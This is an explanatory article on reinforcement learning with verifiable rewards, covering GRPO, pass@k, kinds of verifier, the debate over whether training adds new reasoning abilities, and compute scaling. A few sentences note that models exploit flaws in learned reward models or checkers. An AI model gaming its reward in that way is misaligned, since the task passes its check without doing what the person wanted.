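# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: whether it will keep improving AI models, and where it falls short

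## How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or code that comes with tests. The model makes several attempts at each task, the program grades them, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use RLVR late in training, once the model can already read and write. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model trained this way, in September 2024, and most of the industry soon followed.

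### Pretraining, imitation and human preference

A language model is a large function that takes some text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. In pretraining, the developer sets the weights by running the model over text from the web, books and code, and adjusting them slightly at each position to make the actual next token more probable. This takes a lot of text. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) lists three open models of about eight billion weights each, pretrained on roughly 15 trillion tokens (Apertus), 15.6 trillion (Llama 3.1) and 36 trillion (Qwen 3).

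A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it is a poor assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute this to the training objective, since predicting the next token of a web page is different from doing what a user asks. At OpenAI, they first used supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate the answers to about 13,000 of them, token by token. The researchers then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, a separate "reward model" learned to predict the rankings, and the language model was trained to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

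RLVR keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces the reward model with a checking program, as described in *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that named the method. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with two prompts. The first asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, which has no single correct answer, so the scorer has to weigh clarity, accuracy and completeness. The second asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and a line of code can check that the answer is 77. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on such training runs, summarises the training methods by saying that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste and RLVR teaches judgement.

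Supervised fine-tuning needs a worked solution for every example, and the model learns to copy its approach. RLVR needs only a way to recognise success, because the model writes the solutions itself, so it may find approaches that no contractor would have written down. But the model must already succeed occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce. A learned reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model trained against it for long enough tends to exploit its mistakes. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks for this reason. The programs that check answers in RLVR also have mistakes, but of different kinds.

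### One training step

DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero makes a good running example, since the company trained it with RLVR directly after pretraining, with no supervised fine-tuning in between. (The model as it stands when the reinforcement learning begins, whatever earlier training it has had, is the base model.)

Each training step starts with a sample of tasks. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, define a task as a prompt together with a grader. The environment is the set of files, tools and simulated applications that the model's actions can affect. A mathematics problem hardly needs one. R1-Zero trained on 32 questions per step, drawn from mathematics, coding and logic.

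The model then generates a group of attempts at each task. Each attempt, or rollout, is complete, including all the reasoning before the answer and any use of tools. Attempts at the same question differ because the model picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities. R1-Zero made 16 attempts per question, or 512 per step, each up to 32,768 tokens long and later up to 65,536. A verifier, the program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, scored every one. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the prescribed tags, but the reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

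What the training tries to maximise is the expected reward, usually with a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. In the form that *DéjàQ* (2026) gives, it is

expected value of [ r(x, y) − β · KL(model ‖ reference model) ]

where x is the task, y the attempt, and r is 1 if the verifier accepts the attempt and 0 if it does not. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets how much the drift costs. The penalty exists because a model can get better at the rewarded tasks while it gets worse at everything else. In the experiments in *Tulu 3*, models that moved further from their starting point typically had lower average scores across a broad set of tests. Practice varies all the same. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves the penalty out to encourage exploration. DeepSeek set β at 0.001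 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, which slows drift without putting much of a limit on the total.

To improve the expected reward, the trainer has to decide how strongly to reinforce each attempt. The raw score is a poor guide: a success on a question that the model always gets right is no news. So the algorithms work with an advantage, which measures how much better an attempt did than expected. Ouyang and colleagues used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which a second network of comparable size learns to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops that network, and with it a good deal of memory and computation, and takes the average of the group as the expectation:

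A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, as they always do. The advantages for other splits of eight attempts are as follows.

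| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore gets a strong push, and so does a rare failure, in the opposite direction.

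The step ends with an update to the model's weights. For each token in each attempt, the trainer computes the small change to the weights that would make that token more likely at that position, multiplies the change by the attempt's advantage, and adds up the results. All tokens in an attempt share one advantage, as Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, so a pointless detour in a correct solution gets the same credit as the rest. Several variants of the method give the model richer feedback.

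GRPO also limits how much one batch of attempts can change the model. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and spread them over 16 successive updates, so by the last update the model differed slightly from the one that had generated the attempts. The algorithm corrects for this using the ratio of an attempt's current probability to its probability when it was generated. If the ratio moves too far from 1, GRPO clips it, and moving it further in that direction no longer improves the training objective.

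Then the cycle starts again with new tasks. R1-Zero went through 10,400 steps, which at 512 attempts each makes about 5.3 million attempts.

### Groups in which every attempt gets the same score

The method provides no training signal in the cases shown in the top and bottom rows of the table. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0 and the standard deviation is also 0, so the formula gives 0/0. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight attempts succeed. In both cases, the computer has generated and checked eight long solutions, but their rewards don't differ, so training has nothing to reinforce.

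Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a general form of this. With right-or-wrong rewards, and leaving aside clipping and the drift penalty, the GRPO update on one task equals the group's standard deviation times the average direction that favours the correct attempts minus the average direction that favours the wrong ones. The standard deviations in the table therefore also show how much each group contributes, which is most when half the attempts are correct and nothing when all are correct or all are wrong.

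How often a group is useful depends on the model's chance of success p on the task and on the group size G. If the attempts are independent, all of them succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

chance of a useful group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For a hard task with p = 0.01 and a group of 16, the chance of a useful group is 1 − 0.85, or about 15%. It rises to 81% at p = 0.1, and at p = 0.5 practically every group is useful. Increasing the group size to 64 raises the chance for the 1% task to 47% but takes four times the compute, and no group size helps if p is exactly zero.

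Real problem sets contain many such extremes. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that records how often the small model Llama 3.1 8B solved each one. With groups of 8, 44% of the problems would produce no update on a given draw. The share falls to 32% with groups of 16 and 17% with groups of 64, partly because the model had failed all 64 recorded attempts on 4% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on 7.2%. These figures assume that the model doesn't change. During training the shares shift, because problems the model has mastered start to yield groups in which every answer is correct.

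One response is to discard groups whose answers all got the same reward and draw others until the batch is full, as the GRPO variant DAPO does. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, which used 6,000 artificial problems instead of a language model, DAPO learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Another is to choose better tasks. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that the model passes at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

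Mixing difficulties also helps. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models on multiplication problems with different numbers of digits. When the lengths increased gradually, the shorter problems became learnable first, and progress on them made the longer ones learnable without a preset schedule. With large gaps between lengths, the harder problems gave no learning signal for long stretches, and the models never started improving on some of them.

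### Pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers report results in two measures, and much of the argument about RLVR turns on the difference between them. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt, on average. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. For one problem with success chance p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which popularised the pass@k measure, shows three programming problems on which the model Codex had success chances of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is nearly 100% for the first two problems and about 39% for the third. In the training loop, pass@16 is the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success, so for a hard problem it is very nearly the chance that the group is useful.

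With many problems, one has to work out pass@k for each and then average. Putting the average success rate into the formula gives nonsense. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of 164 problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts. If every problem had had a 28.8% chance, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them; the missing 30% are problems on which a single attempt had almost no hope. There is a smaller trap in the estimation. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts has an estimated p of 0.1, and the formula then puts pass@10 at 65%, although those ten attempts did contain a success. Estimates of this kind come out too low on average. Chen and colleagues therefore make a larger number of attempts n, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k attempts drawn from the n include a correct one:

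1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n.

Pass@k at large k measures coverage, the range of problems that a model can solve at least once in k attempts. It overstates how useful the model is in practice, because somebody has to pick the right attempt out of the k, which is easy with a set of tests but can be very hard without one. Pass@1 better reflects what a user gets from asking a question once.

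### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier compares the model's final answer with a stored one. The model is prompted to put its answer in a set place, often a LaTeX box, so that a short program can extract it and check whether it matches, if necessary by testing whether two expressions are equivalent. The program scores only the final answer, not the reasoning before it.

For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the program on inputs with known outputs. In Lambert's example of a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the tests check that it returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for 10, and the reward is 1 if all of them pass. Some developers give partial credit for passing some of the tests. Many different programs could pass the same tests. The Tülu 3 team, which included Lambert, first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with "ground truth" rewards, but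 chose "verifiable" because many tasks can be checked without having one true answer. Their training included prompts that constrained the form of the answer, each with a small function to check whether the answer complied.

Proof checkers are stricter than answer matching, which checks only the final answer. The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Isabelle or Lean, and the checker confirms that every step follows from the rules. But a proof can pass even if the formal statement doesn't capture the intended problem.

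When the model acts in software, the verifier can inspect the software's final state. In an example Barber and Denain describe, the model must build a pivot table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. In a bug-fixing task, the model starts with a code repository that has failing tests, then edits files and runs commands within its limits, and the grader runs the tests at the end. Work that no program can judge needs other grading methods, such as written criteria and a second model as judge.

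### Origins

Lambert remarks that rewarding a system for getting the right answer is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. Researchers had tried this on language models before the method had a name. In 2022 and 2023, projects such as STaR and TRICE used known answers to improve models' written reasoning, and others trained models with feedback from running code or checking proofs. Lambert says these efforts either did not scale or improved mathematics and code while weakening the model's other abilities.

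*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024. GRPO was later used with verifiable rewards, but in this paper the rewards came from a learned reward model. Training with 64 attempts per question raised a seven-billion-weight model's score on the MATH benchmark of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. On the 2024 AIME, a demanding competition for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% in single attempts, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, and the comparison with GPT-4o does not isolate the effect of the training, because o1 also wrote far more before it answered.

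*Tulu 3* gave the method its name in November 2024 and came with open code and data. It used PPO and about 30,000 prompts, and the gains were modest. The eight-billion-weight model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The larger version stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* reported a much larger gain. R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9% pass@1 on the 2024 AIME during training, and its attempts grew longer without any instruction to do so. The two runs differed in several ways. Tülu 3 applied RLVR last, after fine-tuning and preference training had already produced much of the available improvement, and it capped its larger model's answers at 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek started from a much stronger pretrained model and allowed answers of tens of thousands of tokens. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages,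 so DeepSeek also used supervised fine-tuning and preference training for R1, the model it released for general use. Shi and colleagues note that GRPO remains the usual algorithm for RLVR in late 2026.

R1-Zero's pass@1 could have risen because the model learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or because it now reliably solves problems it used to solve once in twenty tries. How far the method can go depends partly on which of these happens, and partly on how much computation and how many new tasks of the right difficulty the next improvement requires. Training on competition mathematics and code may or may not make a model better at law or medicine, where few people have written verifiers. A reward of 1 means only that an attempt passed the check, which sometimes requires much less than the person who set the task wanted.

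## Whether training adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested and rejected what many people assumed by early that year: that RLVR teaches language models new ways to reason, much as reinforcement learning had led game-playing programs to find their own strategies. Trained models solve more problems than the base models they came from when each gets one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models catch up and usually solve more. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already find, but that it also loses the ability to find some others. Several groups have since disputed this, and the evidence up to late 2026 doesn't fully support either side.

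### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Yue and colleagues mostly compared models that other groups had released. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights, each paired with a version trained with RLVR. The benchmarks ranged from the school problems of GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and made up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

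On every mathematics benchmark, the trained model led at k = 1, and the base model overtook it as k grew. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. On the AIME, one trained model led its base model by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but fell behind as k grew. The curves were similar for programming problems and for mathematics problems with pictures. The trained models mostly solved problems that their base models also solved. The trained 7-billion-weight Qwen model solved 19 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its base model solved those 19 and four more.

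To see how this develops, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

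Most of the pass@1 gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. After that, pass@1 rose by another three points and pass@256 fell by more than four. At 128 problems per step, the model had seen each training problem about 29 times by the end, so some of the decline in pass@256 may be ordinary overfitting.

The decline is also less widespread than the paper's summary suggests. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and three of them matched or slightly beat the base model on the new problems at k = 256. On MATH500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH benchmark, all six beat it by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Every run showed a large gain at pass@1 and little or no gain at pass@256.

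Distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, did better on this measure. A 7-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k, so the test can detect an expansion in coverage.

### How the curves cross

Pass@k for a set of problems depends on how evenly a model's successes are spread across them. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and training raises that rate to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@100 falls from nearly 100% to 50%, because extra attempts don't help with the second problem. The base model has the higher pass@k from k = 7 onward.

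Yue and colleagues found this kind of polarisation when they sorted the Minerva problems by success rate. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, and more had a rate of exactly zero.

Training on correct answers can destroy a model's ability to solve some problems, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. An update that makes an approach more likely on the training problems also makes it more likely elsewhere. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem in which the task is to sum the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model, Qwen3 14B, solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts; one of its correct programs sorted the list first, which makes the calculation fast. After RLVR on mathematics and code, all 1,024 attempts failed because every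 program was too slow. The same training raised pass@1 over the whole benchmark from 19.7% to 31.6%.

Cheng and colleagues also model this process mathematically, treating each attempt as choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Training shifts probability towards strategies that worked on similar training problems and keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the base model. The trained model is then more likely to solve a new problem if one of these strategies works on it, and less likely if none does. Coverage can therefore rise or fall without the model learning any new strategies.

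Training also makes a model's attempts more alike, so each further attempt adds less. To counter this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random, until its output was as random as the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so the loss of variety explains only part of the gap. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 raised pass@128 somewhat. In their test, adding a penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, although one might expect the penalty to preserve the model's range.

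### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1024, or 64%. A base model's answers vary more than a trained model's, so it probably gets more problems right by luck.

Multiple-choice questions are an even worse test of reasoning ability when a model gets many attempts, because guessing will eventually produce the right answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, Cheng and colleagues' base Qwen model reached 100% at k = 1,024, as random guessing would. The trained model got 97.5% because it never chose the right option on a few questions. This lower score shouldn't be counted as a loss of reasoning ability.

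Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions themselves to check whether the reasoning was sound. On GSM8K, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For the AIME, they first removed problems whose answers the model could guess without any reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems that the base model got right, five of the six that allowed a clear verdict had a sound solution. These samples are small, but they show that base models sometimes solve very hard problems properly. The curves also crossed on coding problems, where it's almost impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

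Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning systematically in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT, the written reasoning) are correct. Another language model judged the reasoning several times per attempt. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems.

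When Wen and colleagues graded only the final answers, they got the same crossing curves as Yue and colleagues. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which the base model can't have memorised because they appeared after its training data ended. The gap was smaller on easier benchmarks, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attributed this to the training set, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

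The strength of this evidence depends on the judge, an eight-billion-parameter model. Over 1,024 attempts, even rare errors add up, and a judge biased against untidy solutions would favour the trained model. Wen and colleagues checked doubtful cases by hand and agreed with the judge's rejections, but they still list the reliance on a model as a main limitation.

Their results on code don't depend on a judge. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which was trained with RLVR from a distilled model, had a higher pass@k than that model on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems. Another trained model showed a difference at large k only on the medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite for a different pair of models on the same benchmark. The training recipe seems to matter a good deal, so a result from one recipe doesn't establish a limit for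 the whole method.

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, attempts that use it earn higher rewards on average, and GRPO makes them more common. This effect stops once every attempt in a group has the right answer. In their training run, the model reached that point on most training problems after about 400 steps. At the median, the judge still found fault with around 30% of the correct answers, and the reward could no longer remove those faults.

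### Longer runs and combined skills

Some researchers accept that short training runs mostly make a model's existing abilities more reliable, but argue that longer runs can add new ones. The best-known example is *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, who suspected that earlier experiments had stopped before the model could explore enough and had kept to a single subject such as mathematics. They trained for longer and reported higher coverage and new patterns of reasoning, mainly on tasks where the base model had done badly, though pass@k fell on some tasks. Longer training alone can't explain the gains, because coverage shrank as training went on in the run by Yue and colleagues.

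Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a different reply in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, pointing out that small improvements in each step of a task multiply. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, independently, it completes the whole task with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%. At 70% per step the figure is 16.8%, about 70 times as high. Training that only makes single steps more reliable can therefore take a model from almost never completing a task to completing it about one time in six.

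To test this, Wang and colleagues invented four small algebraic systems, including one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube and another on the rotors of an Enigma machine, so that the models couldn't know the exercises from pretraining. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on 12,800 single operations, then tested them on problems that combined two to five operations, although the models had never practised combining them. Of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable after training, meaning that the trained model succeeded at least 12.5% of the time. The average success rate on these newly solvable problems was about 60%. The trained models' success rates on whole problems closely followed the product of their success rates on the individual steps.

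This is good evidence that practice on easy tasks can lead to success on harder ones, but weaker evidence that the base model couldn't solve the harder ones. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt, as in the example, has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. The training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously mastered, while Qwen lost little.

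Theory helps to say when training can find the right combination of steps. In Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, a model already has all the elementary skills and must learn which to use at each step, from a reward for the final result alone. The direction of learning depends on what they call the task-advantage ratio:

probability of success if the model uses the skill at this step / probability of success if it doesn't

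Training makes the choice more common if the ratio is above 1 and rarer if it is below 1. Suppose the correct first step leads to a right answer only 2% of the time, because the model usually makes a mistake later, while a crude shortcut does so 5% of the time. The ratio for the correct step is 2/5, or 0.4, so training reinforces the shortcut, even though the correct path would always work for a model that could follow it to the end. Training can therefore reinforce the wrong method when the base model is weak. Barzilai and colleagues prove that when the correct step has a clear advantage at every point, training finds the whole sequence in a number of updates that grows with the square of the sequence's length. If partly correct work doesn't improve the odds of a right answer, the number of updates can grow exponentially with the length.

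All of this assumes that some attempts succeed, but on problems at the edge of a model's ability, all the attempts in a group usually fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) try to address this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They first have the model attempt each training problem up to 256 times to find the ones it rarely or never solves. A stronger model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the original model is trained on the solutions by supervised fine-tuning. They then train it with ordinary GRPO on problems chosen for their difficulty, and run the whole cycle three times.

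The new method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points across five models and three benchmarks, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. The new method solved 226 of those but failed on 38 that the base models had solved. However, it combines reinforcement learning with a decisive hint from a teacher, and distillation was already known to extend coverage. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to judge AIME solutions, has a starting pass@1 of 0% on the 2024 AIME. Some of the gain may come from models learning to finish their answers in the expected form.

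### Gains and losses in the same model

Experiments by Cheng and colleagues, published in October 2026, show both effects. They trained Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B for 200 steps on 48,000 mathematics problems, then sampled 1,024 attempts at every problem in six benchmarks. The table gives the results for Qwen.

| Benchmark | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
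| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

In mathematics, coverage usually fell. Counting Gemma and a second Qwen run that included 5,000 coding problems, pass@1024 was lower after training in seven of nine comparisons on the three mathematics benchmarks. The differences on the AIME are tiny in absolute terms, however. In the Qwen run shown in the table, the drop on the 2024 problems comes from two questions, one that the base model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and one that it had solved once. The rise on the 2025 problems also comes from two questions, one of which the trained model solved only once. By Cheng and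 colleagues' own test, chance alone would often produce changes of this size.

The BoxNet results are harder to dismiss. In these tasks the model has to plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets, sometimes through an intermediate square. After training only on mathematics, Qwen solved 51 of 100 tasks at least once, up from 34, and it solved 67 in the run with added coding problems. Gemma went from 16 to 30, while its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. Gemma had fewer successes overall but spread them over more tasks, the reverse of the two-problem example.

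Before training, Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts at one BoxNet task, and after training it succeeded in 749 of 1,024. In a pair of attempts that Cheng and colleagues compared, the plan from before training delivered only the red box, while the one from after training delivered all three boxes and made the required stop on the way. The success counts could reflect a new ability to plan, or the model could have learned to finish what the task asked for.

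Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies Qwen used before and after the mathematics training. They took 240 questions from six benchmarks and collected 16 attempts per question from each version. A language model described the strategy of each attempt and grouped attempts that used the same one, with no indication of which version had produced them. A second model checked the results. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. On one programming question, the base model's attempts used nested loops, a list sorted by value, or a binary search (which repeatedly halves the range being searched). After training, all 16 attempts used the binary search.

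But 12.7% of the trained model's attempts followed a route that didn't occur in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On another programming question, all 16 base attempts compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained attempts used a faster binary search. Sixteen attempts are far too few to show that these methods are new, because a route the base model takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. A second batch of 16 base attempts would also contain some routes that the first one lacked, and without knowing how many, the 12.7% is difficult to interpret. The base model could clearly already use binary search, since it had done so on the first question.

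### A larger model trained on software work

The models in these experiments have at most 32 billion weights, and most of the tasks have short answers. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, describes training a much larger model in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026). It took Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights, continued its pretraining on code, and then applied reinforcement learning in simulations of realistic coding sessions. On held-out tasks, both the average score and the best score out of several attempts rose steadily throughout the reinforcement learning. Cursor takes this as a sign that the model learned to reach more correct solutions, rather than only repeating a few familiar ones more reliably.

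Cursor's training differs from the academic runs in ways that could preserve variety. The model never trains on the same prompt twice, and later stages put more weight on harder tasks. But a higher score for the best of several attempts may not mean that the model solves more tasks, because Cursor rewards coding style and brevity as well as correctness. A rise in the best of a few attempts is also compatible with the findings of Yue and colleagues, whose base models often outperformed the trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

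The same report has evidence that the base model matters. Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, followed by brief fine-tuning and identical reinforcement learning runs. The lower the model's prediction error on Cursor's own code before reinforcement learning, the higher its reward afterwards. These are only three data points, but they fit the view that RLVR builds on what pretraining supplied. A better starting point would also help a model learn new things, though, so the result doesn't show that RLVR adds nothing.

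### What would settle the question

A base model gives practically every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would write any proof, as random typing would. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to practical numbers of attempts. The question is therefore how likely the base model was to succeed before training, and experiments so far can't measure very small chances. If a model fails in all of n attempts, its chance of success could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. This upper limit is 2.3% for the 128 attempts of Wang and colleagues and 0.3% for the 1,024 of Cheng and colleagues. Ordinary RLVR can learn from successes that occur once in a few hundred attempts if it tries the problem often enough.

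A better test would start with problems that a trained model solves reliably and that can't be solved by guessing, such as formal proofs or programs with thorough tests. The base model would get 100,000 attempts at each, with a prompt explaining the required format. If it solved most of them at least a few times, that would be good evidence for the view of Yue and colleagues. If it solved almost none, we would have to conclude that training had built the solutions from smaller steps. Checkpoints from the middle of training could then show whether those steps became reliable before full solutions appeared. AI proofs of open problems don't settle the question, because we don't know how often the base models would have found them.

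Whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable matters little to someone who uses the finished model. If the trained model solves a problem 60% of the time and its base model would have needed 100,000 attempts, the trained model can in practice do something new. Running the base model 100,000 times instead would be expensive, even when a verifier could pick out the correct solution.

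Whether a model can learn from a problem in practice depends on its initial chance of solving it. If that chance is one in 100,000, only about one in 6,000 groups of 16 attempts will contain a success, so the model will almost never learn from the problem directly. The developer first has to raise the chance, for example by training the model on easier problems that use the same steps, as Wang and colleagues did, or by pretraining it more on the subject.

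## How performance grows with training compute

In pretraining, developers can use small runs to predict how good a model will be after a large one, because its prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. Nobody had published comparable curves for large RLVR runs until *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reported experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The longest run took 100,000. DeepSeek had used about as many GPU-hours, on older chips, for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which was less than 4% of what it used for pretraining.

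### An S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues describe the progress of a run with the formula

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, and R(C) is the pass rate on problems held out from the training set. R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

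The table shows the pass rate for two values of B, using the invented values R0 = 0.30, A = 0.70 and Cmid = 1,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate if B = 1 | Pass rate if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 100,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With B = 1, the first two tenfold increases in compute each add 16 percentage points, but the third adds only three. On a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the compute by ten, the curve looks like a stretched S. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81 times the compute if B = 1, and nine times if B = 2.

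GRPO gives some reason to expect this shape. The model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, so progress should be slow while successes are rare, and slow again once most of the problems are either mastered or out of reach.

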